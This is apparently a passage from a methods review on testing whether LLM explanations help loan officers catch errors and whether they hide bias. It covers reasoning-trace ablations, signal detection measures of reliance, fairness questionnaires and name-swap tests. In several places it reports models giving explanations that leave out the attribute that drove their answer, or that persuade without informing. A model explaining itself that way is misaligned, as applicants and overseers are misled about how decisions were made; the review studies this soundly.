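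The method can also miss steps that matter. In a problem about sheep, most people chose the statement that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which the calculation needs. This answer counted as wrong, presumably because the trace repeats the fact just before the target step, so the model could still use it after the original statement was deleted. The method also misses any influence that passes through the steps in between, because those steps stay in place.

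The results for the two models fit this objection. People scored 37.8% on traces from DeepSeek-R1 but 20.9% on those from Qwen3-32B, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Readers who merely failed to understand the traces should score near chance, so the lower score suggests that they were consistently looking for something else, such as the steps the argument depends on.

Levy and colleagues could reply that if "Okay, let's see" changes what a model writes next, the effect is real and readers miss it. The study shows that people can't identify which sentences affect the next one in these traces. It gives much weaker support to the broader claim that people misunderstand how the model reached its answer, because a reader who is wrong about filler phrases can still understand the calculation.

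A better test would measure effects on the decision and use many runs. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single trace is not enough to support claims about causes, because the model could have written many others. They cut a trace just before a sentence and have the model write the rest 100 times. They then compare the outcomes when the new sentence differs in meaning from the original with the outcomes when the original is kept. Models often reintroduce the removed idea later, so a stricter version counts only continuations in which it never reappears.

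They also found that sentences written by hand or copied from other traces usually had little effect on a model's decisions, while sentences the model itself produced at that point had larger and more consistent effects. Deleting a step and keeping the text after it is also an artificial edit, because the model generated the later sentences with the deleted one in its context.

The lender could combine this method with the multiple-choice format. Suppose the model refuses the applicant in 90 of 100 continuations that keep a sentence about missed payments in the applicant's area, but in only 40 of 100 where that idea never appears. The sentence then matters to the decision. "Let me go through the file" would probably have no such effect, even if deleting it changed the wording of the next line. Officers could then choose which of four sentences had the largest effect on the refusal, and filler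 phrases would no longer be the correct answers.

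## Measuring answer accuracy and appropriate reliance

A loan officer could predict the model's answers perfectly and still accept all its mistakes. To test whether explanations help officers catch errors, the lender needs files whose correct decision it knows. Repayment records supply only some of these, because they show which approved applicants defaulted but not whether refused applicants would have repaid. The lender could instead have experienced staff decide past files by its written policy, without seeing the model's answers, and keep the files on which they agree. This gives a clear standard but removes the borderline files, where officers may need the most help.

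### Why the model's accuracy has to be controlled

Suppose officer A accepts every answer the model gives, while officer B reviews each answer and accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Their results depend heavily on the model's accuracy.

| Model's accuracy | Officer A's correct decisions | Officer B's correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 89% |
| 80% | 80% | 86% |
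| 50% | 50% | 80% |

Officer B behaves the same way in every row. With a model that is right 95% of the time, B gets 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 89% of decisions right and looks worse than A. A scores higher whenever the model is right more than 87.5% of the time. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, accepting everything is the better policy with such a model. But A's score measures only the model's accuracy, and it would be the same if every letter were blank. A study that used a very accurate model and reported only overall accuracy could therefore rate an explanation highest because it leads people to accept everything.

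An accurate model gives researchers few mistakes to study. If each participant sees 20 cases and the model is right on 95% of them, each participant sees only one wrong answer. Researchers therefore choose cases so that the model is wrong on a fixed share, often half. When half the answers are wrong, a participant who accepts all of them scores 50%, and researchers collect as many judgements of wrong answers as of correct ones. However, participants may notice how often the model fails and become more suspicious of it than they would be of the real system.

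### Sensitivity and response bias

Two acceptance rates describe what people do with the model's answers:

H = correct answers accepted ÷ all correct answers

F = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

In signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people tell signals from noise, these are the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the theory to AI advice in this way. Two further measures follow from the rates:

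d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the point on the standard normal distribution below which a proportion p of values fall, so z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

In signal detection theory, every answer gives the user some impression of how right it is. Correct answers tend to look better than wrong ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap, like two bell curves side by side. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) expresses in standard deviations. At d′ = 0, the user can't tell correct answers from wrong ones. The user accepts any answer that looks better than some threshold, and the response bias, c, is the position of that threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. The user accepts answers readily when c is negative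 and reluctantly when it is positive.

For officer B, z(0.90) = 1.28 and z(0.30) = −0.52, so d′ = 1.81 and c = −0.38. These values don't depend on the model's accuracy. Officer A's rates are both 100%, where z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of cases. If A accepts ten correct answers and ten wrong ones, both rates become 10.5/11, or 95%, which gives d′ = 0 and c = −1.69.

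A negative c is not necessarily a fault. If the model is right with probability a and both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best threshold is

c = ln((1 − a)/a) ÷ d′

The best threshold is 0 when the model is right 50% of the time. For an officer with d′ = 1 and a model that is right 80% of the time, it is −1.39. With that threshold, the officer accepts 97% of the correct answers and 81% of the wrong ones. This makes 81.4% of decisions right, only 1.4 points better than accepting everything. An officer with modest sensitivity therefore adds very little to a good model, even with the best threshold. The calculation changes if the lender considers one kind of mistake much worse than the other.

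### Four kinds of explanation compared

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't check the answer themselves. They recruited high school graduates online and gave each eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. DeepSeek R1 had answered half of these problems correctly and half incorrectly. Everyone got the same four problems, plus four chosen at random from a larger set.

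Each participant saw one of five versions, with 25 people per version:

- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace by GPT-4o mini
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, which argued that the answer was correct
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons why it might be correct and reasons why it might be wrong

Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote both kinds of post-hoc explanation. Participants decided whether each answer was correct and earned a 25-cent bonus for each decision they got right. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the acceptance rates.

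| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers, correct or not. They report that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell correct answers from wrong ones.

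Compared with no explanation, the trace raised acceptance of correct answers by almost 15 points, while acceptance of wrong answers barely changed (54.0% and 54.2%). The table therefore doesn't support the idea that traces persuade people indiscriminately, which should have raised both rates. People who saw the trace separated correct answers from wrong ones about as well as people who saw the two-sided explanation (d′ of 0.57 and 0.54), and both groups judged 60.4% of answers correctly.

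The paper also describes the two-sided explanation as the only version with which people accepted more correct answers and rejected more wrong ones than with no explanation, but the summary did both too, as did the trace by a very small margin. The same problem affects the paper's main measure, false trust, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. All four explanations lowered it, from 47.3% with no explanation to between 40.9% and 43.9%. False trust also depends on the model's accuracy. If the same people accepted answers at the same rates from a model that was right 95% of the time, false trust with no explanation would be about 4.5%.

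The trace and the two-sided explanation differ mainly in response bias. Trace readers accepted more answers, both correct and wrong. A lender that considers accepting a wrong answer much worse than checking a correct one needlessly could reasonably prefer the two-sided version. Palod and colleagues make a similar argument when they use a score that penalises accepting a wrong answer more than rejecting a correct one. But this preference rests on people being more cautious, and doesn't show that they became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

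### How much of this is noise?

Each rate in the table comes from about 100 judgements, 25 people with four answers of each kind. The approximate standard error of d′ is the square root of

H(1 − H)/(n × φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F)/(m × φ(z(F))²)

where n and m are the numbers of correct and wrong answers judged, and φ is the height of the normal curve at that point. For the trace, this gives √(0.0186 + 0.0158), or 0.19, and the other versions are similar.

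| Comparison | Difference in d′ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided explanation minus nothing | 0.38 | −0.12 to 0.88 |
| Reasoning trace minus nothing | 0.42 | −0.09 to 0.92 |
| Two-sided explanation minus trace | −0.04 | −0.54 to 0.47 |

All three intervals include zero, as does the interval for the average of all four explanations compared with none (0.33, from −0.07 to 0.72). The study therefore can't establish that any explanation improved sensitivity, or which improved it most. The evidence for persuasion is only slightly stronger. With the one-sided explanation, c was 0.24 lower than with no explanation, and the interval for the difference runs from −0.49 to 0.01.

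These intervals are probably too narrow because they treat all judgements as independent, even though each person made eight judgements and half of all judgements concerned the same four problems. Palod and colleagues report no intervals or significance tests for these comparisons. Even if the judgements were independent, the study would have needed around 80 people per version to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 in d′.

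They also divided the results by how well participants thought they could solve each problem. When people said they might solve it given more time, they judged 64.0% of answers correctly with the two-sided explanation and 61.7% with the trace. When they said they couldn't solve it, they judged 56.7% correctly with the two-sided explanation and 58.9% with the trace. People who said they already knew the answer did best with no explanation (80.0%). The groups are too small to support firm conclusions, but the results show no clear advantage for the two-sided explanation.

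### Does arguing both sides make people more discerning?

An older study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), points to the same distinction between caution and discernment. Eighty people, 16 in each of five conditions, checked claims about facts in Wikipedia. People judged 59% of claims correctly without help and 74% with one-sided explanations from GPT-3.5, which was itself right about 78% of claims.

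That average is misleading because it combines 87% accuracy when the model was right with only 35% when it was wrong, which is below the 49% people managed without help. When people caught a mistake, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one explanation labeled a claim false and then listed facts that supported it.

With two-sided explanations, people judged 73% of claims correctly where the one-sided explanation was right, and 56% where it was wrong. Si and colleagues describe this as reduced over-reliance with some loss elsewhere. Since each claim was either true or false, their figures can be turned into acceptance rates:

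| Shown with the claim | Agreed with the model when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 65% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 44% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 0.91 | −0.35 |

The people in the last two rows never saw the model's verdict, so "agreed" means they reached the same conclusion as the model. Sensitivity was almost identical with the two kinds of explanation, but response bias changed a lot. Arguing both sides seems to have removed people's bias toward accepting the model's verdict without making them any better at spotting its errors. With so few people per condition, a moderate difference in sensitivity could have gone undetected. The Wikipedia passages were at least as good as either explanation, but people needed about two and a half minutes per claim to use them, versus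 one minute with the one-sided explanation.

One example from Palod and colleagues suggests why two-sided explanations may add little information. For an integral that R1 had solved correctly, the reasons against the answer were only possible mistakes, such as computing one term as −1 instead of 1. A model can produce such a list for any answer. In the loan case, it could write "the applicant's income may have been misread" as easily about a correct refusal as about a wrong one. An officer would have to check the file to make use of it.

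### Which explanations seem to show how the model reached its answer?

After each problem, Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces.

This is close to the reverse of how much information each explanation could contain about how R1 reached its answer. DeepSeek V3 received only the problem and R1's final answer, whereas R1's trace could at least have influenced that answer. Nobody tested whether the traces were faithful, and people may have disliked their length and layout. Even so, a rating that puts another model's justification 26 points ahead of the trace is a poor guide to how R1 reached its answer.

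The ratings were also closely tied to whether people accepted the answer. Participants accepted it 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they didn't. The paper's figures put R1's accuracy at about 55% when people found the trace helpful and 44% when they didn't. If that small gap is real, people relied on helpfulness more than its weak link to correctness justified. But they rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

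### Sources and visible contradictions

Much stronger evidence comes from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no style factual questions each, along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta that was right half the time. Every participant saw all eight combinations of correct or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources. The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong. The explanations were therefore justifications produced on request, whereas Palod and colleagues used mistakes that R1 had really made.

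| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The negative values of d′ come from the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer was usually the more believable one. The values can be used to compare the versions on these questions, but they are weak evidence of how well people recognise errors in general.

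Explanations mostly changed the response bias, raising acceptance of correct and wrong answers alike. The small rise in d′ is within noise. Sources raised acceptance of correct answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, and the difference between these effects was significant (p = 0.002). The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which a lender can't take for granted. Participants opened at least one link in only about a quarter of the cases where links were available. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, though more careful people may be more likely to click.

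These results also show that the model's accuracy can change which version looks best. With Theta right half the time, people answered 52.6% of questions correctly with sources alone and 47.7% with explanations alone. If Theta were right 90% of the time and the acceptance rates stayed the same, people would answer 69.2% correctly with sources alone and 72.1% with explanations alone. The ranking changes when Theta's accuracy is about 75%. A lender that tested letters with an unusually error-prone model might therefore choose a different letter than it would have with its real model, even if its officers behaved identically in both tests.

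People rated how well each answer was justified on a scale from 1 to 7. When answers came with an explanation, people rated correct ones 5.52 and wrong ones 5.51, so the ratings did not help identify the errors. With sources alone, the ratings were 4.45 for correct answers and 3.90 for wrong ones, so they reflected correctness to some extent.

People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanations contradicted themselves. They accepted 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were contradictory. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Only three questions were involved, and the researchers did not add the contradictions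 deliberately, so those questions may have differed in other ways too. The finding still fits what Si and colleagues observed.

### When explanations improve decisions

Explanations might be more useful when people can check the argument step by step. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of task, both with an AI that was right on six of ten questions. In one experiment, 100 people solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In another, 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each condition had 20 people.

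| Shown to participants | Correct on visual puzzles | Correct on logic questions |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer alone | 53.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and explanation from a language model | 57.0% | 72.5% |
| Answer and the model's probability for each option | 60.5% | 47.0% |
| Answer and explanation by LSAT experts | Not tested | 55.5% |

On the logic questions, people who saw the model's explanations were considerably more accurate than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time. They accepted 89.2% of its correct answers, and when it was wrong they found the right answer 47.5% of the time, more than in any other condition. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a verbal explanation suits a verbal problem, but that people have to translate it into shapes to use it on a visual one. The probabilities helped little on the logic questions because the model usually gave its answer a probability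 close to 100%, whether or not the answer was right.

On the visual puzzles, people who saw explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the probabilities. The first version of the paper concluded that fluent explanations raise confidence and reliance without reliably improving accuracy, and that they hide errors. But its main significance test for the puzzles also included people with no AI, who got 24.6% right, and an automatic policy that passed only uncertain cases to a person, which got 69.5% right. Because these groups differed so much, the test could be significant even if the forms of support did not differ from each other. A later revision, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, reports no significant differences between the forms of support on the puzzles (p = 0.055 for correcting errors), though the benefit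 on the logic questions remains.

A smaller experiment by the same researchers separated the effect of the answer from that of the explanation. They had 27 people solve visual puzzles alone, then see the AI's answer, then see an explanation, with a chance to change their minds each time. Accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence stayed about the same after the answer, then rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation (p = 0.010), even though accuracy did not improve.

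The first version also describes ratings such as clarity and trust as poor predictors of performance, but its own results partly contradict this. For the logic questions, people rated the language model's explanations as clearer than the experts' (4.40 and 3.70 out of 5) and also answered more accurately with the model's explanations. For the visual puzzles, they rated the probabilities clearest and were also most accurate with them.

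In these experiments, correcting an error means choosing the right option, which is harder than rejecting the AI's answer. Someone who rejects a wrong answer and then picks another wrong one gets no credit. The correction rate therefore doesn't equal 1 − F, and d′ can't be calculated from it. The correction rate would equal 1 − F for a yes-or-no loan decision, but not if officers also had to set the amount or the interest rate.

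A larger study shows how much information researchers lose when they don't separate correct answers from wrong ones. In *Beyond Transparency*, Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025) had 406 participants judge news articles with an AI system's rating of how truthful each one was. Some saw only the rating, some also saw highlighted passages and a readability score, and some saw a written explanation. Participants rated both versions with explanations as significantly more understandable and useful than the version without one, but Schmitt and colleagues conclude that explanations don't consistently improve performance. Median accuracy was higher with the written explanations, but accuracy also varied more between participants.

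The study doesn't report accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong, so the larger spread could have several causes. Some people may have become better at spotting errors, or some may have followed the AI more. The written explanations came from human fact-checkers, as a stand-in for an ideal AI system. The study is therefore better evidence that people like good explanations than that they benefit from explanations written by a language model.

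### Deciding before seeing the model's answer

Most of these experiments count an answer as accepted if the person's final decision agrees with the AI's. But an officer who would have refused the applicant anyway isn't relying on the model. To measure reliance more directly, researchers can ask for a decision before showing the model's answer, then look only at cases where the initial decision and the answer differ.

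Berger and colleagues analyzed ten datasets from medicine, fact-checking and other fields in which people answered before seeing the AI's answer. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with people and was right, they switched to its answer in only 34% of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, they switched in 20%. These rates give a d′ of 0.43 and a c of +0.63. Sensitivity was again low, but the bias was in the opposite direction because people mostly kept their own answer. Answering first probably contributed to this difference but may not fully explain it, because the tasks and AI systems also differed from those in the other studies. The lender should therefore expect acceptance rates to differ depending on whether its officers decide before or after they see the model's answer.

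To avoid asking people to judge the AI's advice, Berger and colleagues suggest having one person and the AI decide independently. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, and it was better in 11 of 16 comparisons with advice that came with an explanation. It worked poorly when people were hardly better than chance on their own. It also required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and a lender would have to weigh that expense against the cost of its current mistakes.

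## Checking perceived fairness against measured bias

A loan officer sees one file at a time and an applicant sees only their own decision, so neither can easily tell whether a model treats one group worse than another. The lender can ask applicants how fair they found the decision and its explanation. It can also test for bias by changing the name on each application to one associated with another group and counting how many decisions change. Applicants may rate the decisions as fair even when this test shows a clear bias.

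### The four dimensions of perceived fairness

Many fairness questionnaires adapt scales from workplace research, which divides perceived fairness into four dimensions. *From Organizational Justice Perceptions to Turnover Intentions*, a study of employees, measures them with 20 items, with a Cronbach's alpha between 0.87 and 0.92 for each dimension. The table shows one item from each dimension, shortened and adapted to the loan.

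| Dimension | Workplace item | Possible loan version |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive (the outcome) | My pay and promotions reflect my effort. | The decision reflects my finances. |
| Procedural (the process) | My organisation applies its procedures consistently. | The lender applies the same rules to everyone. |
| Interpersonal (the treatment) | My manager has treated me politely. | The letter treated me with respect. |
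| Informational (the explanation) | My manager has explained the procedures reasonably. | The letter reasonably explained how the lender decided. |

An explanation can change ratings on all four dimensions of fairness without changing any decision. Informational and interpersonal fairness concern the communication itself, so a fuller or politer letter may actually be fairer in those respects. Procedural and distributive fairness concern the rules and the outcome, so a new letter changes only what applicants believe about them.

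The review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) describes research in which explanations lowered perceived fairness when they helped people see that a division was uneven, and raised it when they showed that the division was equal. In that research, the ratings reflected whether the division was equal because the explanations made this visible.

Some questionnaires ask about bias directly. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), people rated whether hiring or bail decisions in their country are consistent, accurate, ethical and "free of bias", then answered again imagining that an algorithm was in use. This works for studying public opinion, but a loan applicant can only guess whether a lender is free of bias. *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026), a study of AI job interviewers, measures perceived bias separately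 from procedural and distributive fairness, using four items on whether participants thought their own ethnicity or gender influenced the interview. These items separate suspected discrimination from other complaints, but they don't show whether discrimination occurred.

### How more explanation changes the ratings

Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, tested how the amount of explanation affects ratings of a loan refusal. Their system was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, rather than a language model. The 397 participants read about other people whose applications a company had refused. Each saw one of four amounts of explanation and rated informational fairness and trustworthiness from 1 to 5.

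| What participants saw | Informational fairness | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Only the refusal | 2.71 | 3.01 |
| The 11 factors considered and the applicant's values | 2.93 | 3.10 |
| The same, plus a ranking of the factors by importance | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| The same, plus three changes that would have led to approval | 3.68 | 3.51 |

Informational fairness rose by almost one point, about twice as much as trustworthiness. The list of factors alone did not significantly change either. The share of people who felt they lacked information to judge the procedure fell from 79% with only the refusal to 22% with the fullest explanation.

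Schoeffer and colleagues also fitted a statistical model of how the ratings are related. More information was associated with higher informational fairness (0.37), which was associated with higher trust (0.78). Information also had a small negative direct effect on trust (−0.09), so the total effect was 0.37 × 0.78 − 0.09 = 0.20. One interpretation is that people trusted the system more because they felt better informed, although some of what they learned lowered their trust. Participants rated fairness and trust in the same questionnaire, so the model can't prove that one caused the other.

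In their comments, some participants took the inclusion of gender in the list of factors as a sign of bad intent. Many felt better once they learned that gender ranked last. But the ranking describes the model's overall behaviour, so gender could still have decided some individual cases. Participants were reacting to how the company presented gender, without knowing how much it had affected the applicant in question.

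Schoeffer and colleagues did not measure whether the system was fair, and they point out that their fairness ratings don't assess this. To assess it, they suggest showing people explanations from a trustworthy system and an untrustworthy one. For the untrustworthy system, more explanation should ideally raise informational fairness but lower trust. If trust rises anyway, the explanations are encouraging people to rely on a bad system. A lender could run this experiment with a deliberately biased version of its model.

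### A questionnaire that supplies the comparison

*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer questionnaire that makes unfair treatment much easier to see. It uses five scenarios written for people in Bangladesh. In the first, a ride-sharing app quotes the respondent 320 taka and a friend 250 for the same trip at the same time, although their ride histories are almost identical. Respondents say whether this is fair, how harmed they would feel, and whether an explanation of the pricing would make it fairer.

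The questions cover awareness of unfairness, perceived harm, differences between contexts and what users expect, rather than the four dimensions. Rasel and colleagues piloted them with 8 to 10 people and were still collecting data when they published, so they give no reliability figures. Some items need more work. All respondents get the question "Why do you think this is unfair?", including those who have just called the pricing fair. Most rating scales run from low to high, but one runs from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", which makes mistakes more likely.

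All five scenarios mention what a friend or classmate got, so they measure how people judge unequal treatment once they know about it. The lender could learn from this how applicants would react to a bias in its model, but not whether they would notice one.

### Swapping the name

To measure bias in the decisions, the lender takes 200 applications and makes two copies of each, identical except for the name. One copy has a name typical of group A and the other a name typical of group B. The invented results are:

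| | Group B copy approved | Group B copy refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A copy approved** | 120 | 26 |
| **Group A copy refused** | 10 | 44 |

The decision changed in 36 pairs. That number alone doesn't show bias, because a language model can change its answer by chance. But chance should favour each group about equally often, which would give a split near 18 to 18. McNemar's test checks whether the actual split is too uneven for that:

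χ² = (26 − 10)² / (26 + 10) = 256/36 = 7.1

The p-value is about 0.008. An exact calculation, which is safer with so few changed pairs, gives 0.011. The 164 pairs with the same decision don't enter the formula, but they affect the measured size of the bias. The model approved 73% of the group A copies and 65% of the group B copies, a gap of 8 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 14. The lender should report the gap as well as the p-value.

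A name also suggests several traits at once, such as ethnicity, social class and age, so the test shows the effect of the names rather than of any single trait. The lender should use many names for each group so that the result doesn't depend on any one name.

The test can also miss bias that doesn't depend on the name. In the running example, the model refuses people because of their postcode. Both copies of an application have the same postcode, so a name swap would find nothing, even if most people in that postcode belonged to group B. The lender needs to swap postcodes too, and to compare approval rates for real applicants with similar finances.

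### Whether the explanation mentions the attribute

The next check uses the 36 pairs in which the decision changed. For each pair, someone reads the refusal letter and notes whether it gives the applicant's name, or the group the name suggests, as a reason. If no letter does and most cite debts, the letters probably leave out an influence on the decision. Some of the 36 decisions may have changed by chance, so the lender should run each pair many times and keep only the pairs with a clear difference in approval rates.

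Turpin and colleagues published the classic evidence of this kind of omission in 2023, using questions from BBQ, the social bias dataset described earlier. According to *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), their version has 2,592 questions. Each describes two people or groups who differ in one attribute, such as age, race or religion, and asks something the text doesn't reveal. The models often gave the stereotyped answer and justified it with other details, without mentioning the attribute that had influenced them. Matton and colleagues later edited concepts and found similar omissions, including explanations that never mentioned gender although it affected the answer.

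*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* also reports that the language model that rewrote the BBQ questions to make swaps often mixed up which answer referred to which person. Neutral labels such as "Person 1" made the measurements more valid. A lender that uses a model to edit its files should have someone check a sample of the edits.

### Comparing the explanations that each group gets

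A model can make the same decision about two people but explain it more carefully to one of them. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, looked for such differences with 80 prompt templates on hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each template had two versions that differed only in the person's demographic details, usually signalled by the name. The prompt stated the decision and asked the model only to explain it. Five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced a total of 400 pairs of explanations.

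Software then scored each explanation on eight measures. It measured length by counting words, and depth by grouping sentences with similar meanings and counting each group as one reason. It rated tone with a sentiment score from −1 to +1. Other measures covered reading level and hedging words such as "might" and "possibly". The two explanations in a pair differed on average by 29.9 words and 3.7 reasons.

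Veldanda reports significant disparities on all eight measures, with p-values below 10⁻⁶², but these p-values provide almost no evidence of bias. They come from testing whether the absolute difference within each pair is greater than zero, and an absolute difference can't be negative. If each of 400 pairs differed at all, even randomly, the test would give a p-value of around 10⁻⁶⁷, which is about what Veldanda reports for several measures.

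The effect sizes have the same flaw because they divide the average absolute difference by its standard deviation. Normally distributed noise alone would give an effect size of 1.32, well above the 0.86 that the paper classes as a large effect for reading level.

The signed differences are better evidence, because random differences in opposite directions cancel out. A minus sign means that the first group got less.

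| Comparison | Pairs | Difference in words | Difference in reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 105 | +17.3* | +1.25* |
| Racial minorities and White people | 145 | −2.2 | +0.44 |
| Older and younger people | 75 | −2.6 | −0.31 |
| Muslims and Christians | 40 | −14.2 | −1.55* |

The asterisks mark p-values below 0.05. None of the differences in tone was significant. Of the 25 differences Veldanda tested this way across all groups and measures, 4 were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Women probably got longer explanations in this test. The result for Muslims is weaker because it comes from eight templates given to five models. There was no clear difference for racial minorities.

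Some of the variation may come from the setup. Qwen3 32B's two explanations differed in length by 74 words on average, compared with 12.6 for Llama 3.3 70B, and Qwen sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one name and several paragraphs for the other. Veldanda limited each response to 512 tokens (short pieces of text) and removed Qwen's reasoning before scoring. If the reasoning counted towards the limit, long reasoning would have left little room for the explanation.

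The lender can avoid most of these problems by also swapping names within the same group. Suppose letters for two group A names differ by 28 words on average, and letters for a group A name and a group B name differ by 30. Nearly all of the 30-word difference would then come from changing the name, whatever the group. The lender should then check whether one group's letters are consistently shorter or colder. It should also ask people to rate a sample, because Veldanda collected no human ratings and a reader may not notice 17 extra words.

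The lender should also compare faithfulness between groups. Older explanation methods approximate a complicated model with a simpler one, and research reported by MIT News found that these approximations were often significantly less accurate for minority groups. Letters could have the same problem even if their length and tone were the same for everyone.

### The same decision for different reasons

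A model might also approve two similar people for different reasons, such as one for her income and the other for his job history. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, tried to measure this in credit decisions. They used small neural networks that take tables of numbers as input, so their results don't apply directly to language models.

They matched each person with someone from the other group who had the same recorded outcome and similar values on a chosen list of financial features. For each person, they used the model's gradients to calculate how much every feature contributed to its output. They scaled each list of contributions to length 1, giving g for one person and g′ for the match, and calculated

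inconsistency = ½ × ‖g − g′‖

The result is 0 if the two lists have the same proportions and 1 if they are exactly opposite. Popoola and Sheppard treat it as hidden bias when a pair has the same prediction but different reasoning.

| Data | Protected attribute | Hidden bias with six comparison methods | Hidden bias after training for consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (1,000 people) | Gender | 68% to 92% | 17% |
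| US mortgages, 2024 | Race | 50% to 53% | 1% |

Five of the six comparison methods were designed to make outcomes fairer. On German Credit, three of them put about 90% of people in the hidden-bias category, compared with 68% for a model with no fairness constraint. Training for consistency sharply reduced this share, and F1, a common accuracy score, fell only slightly on German Credit, from 0.826 to 0.815. A large improvement is unsurprising, though, because the training directly rewarded a better score on this measure. The mortgage figures also call for some caution because the paper gives the average inconsistency after training as 0.26 in its text and 0.159 in its results table.

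A more basic problem is that matched people still differ in other ways. Suppose a model adds one point for each unit of savings and each year of job tenure above the average. One applicant gets 3 points from savings and 1 from tenure, and the matched applicant gets 1 and 3. The model has applied the same rule to both, but the inconsistency is 0.45. The comparison methods scored between 0.54 and 0.56 on German Credit, where the listed matching features did not include job tenure. Popoola and Sheppard accept that differences between matched people can raise the score, but argue that good matching limits this.

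Their synthetic data gives another reason for doubt. They generated the correct answers only from financial features unrelated to group membership, so an accurate model was unlikely to treat the groups differently. The unconstrained model was very accurate, yet 39% of people fell into the hidden-bias category. The measure probably counts many ordinary differences between people as bias.

Name swaps avoid the matching problem because everything else in the two files is identical. In the 44 pairs where the model refused both copies, the lender can count how often only one of the two letters cites debts. McNemar's test then shows whether one group's letters cite debts more often. The test covers only the stated reasons, however, and a model could state the same reasons for both groups while basing its decisions on different ones.

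### Why applicants can't detect the bias

Suppose the lender surveys its applicants, and both groups rate the explanations 4.2 out of 5 for fairness. These ratings are compatible with the bias found in the name test, because that bias is a difference between two decisions on the same file, and each applicant sees only one of them.

The model refused 70 of the group B copies. It also refused the group A copy in 44 of those cases and approved it in the other 26. An applicant in either set of cases could get the same letter about debts and find its figures correct, but couldn't tell from the letter whether the model would have approved the application under another name.

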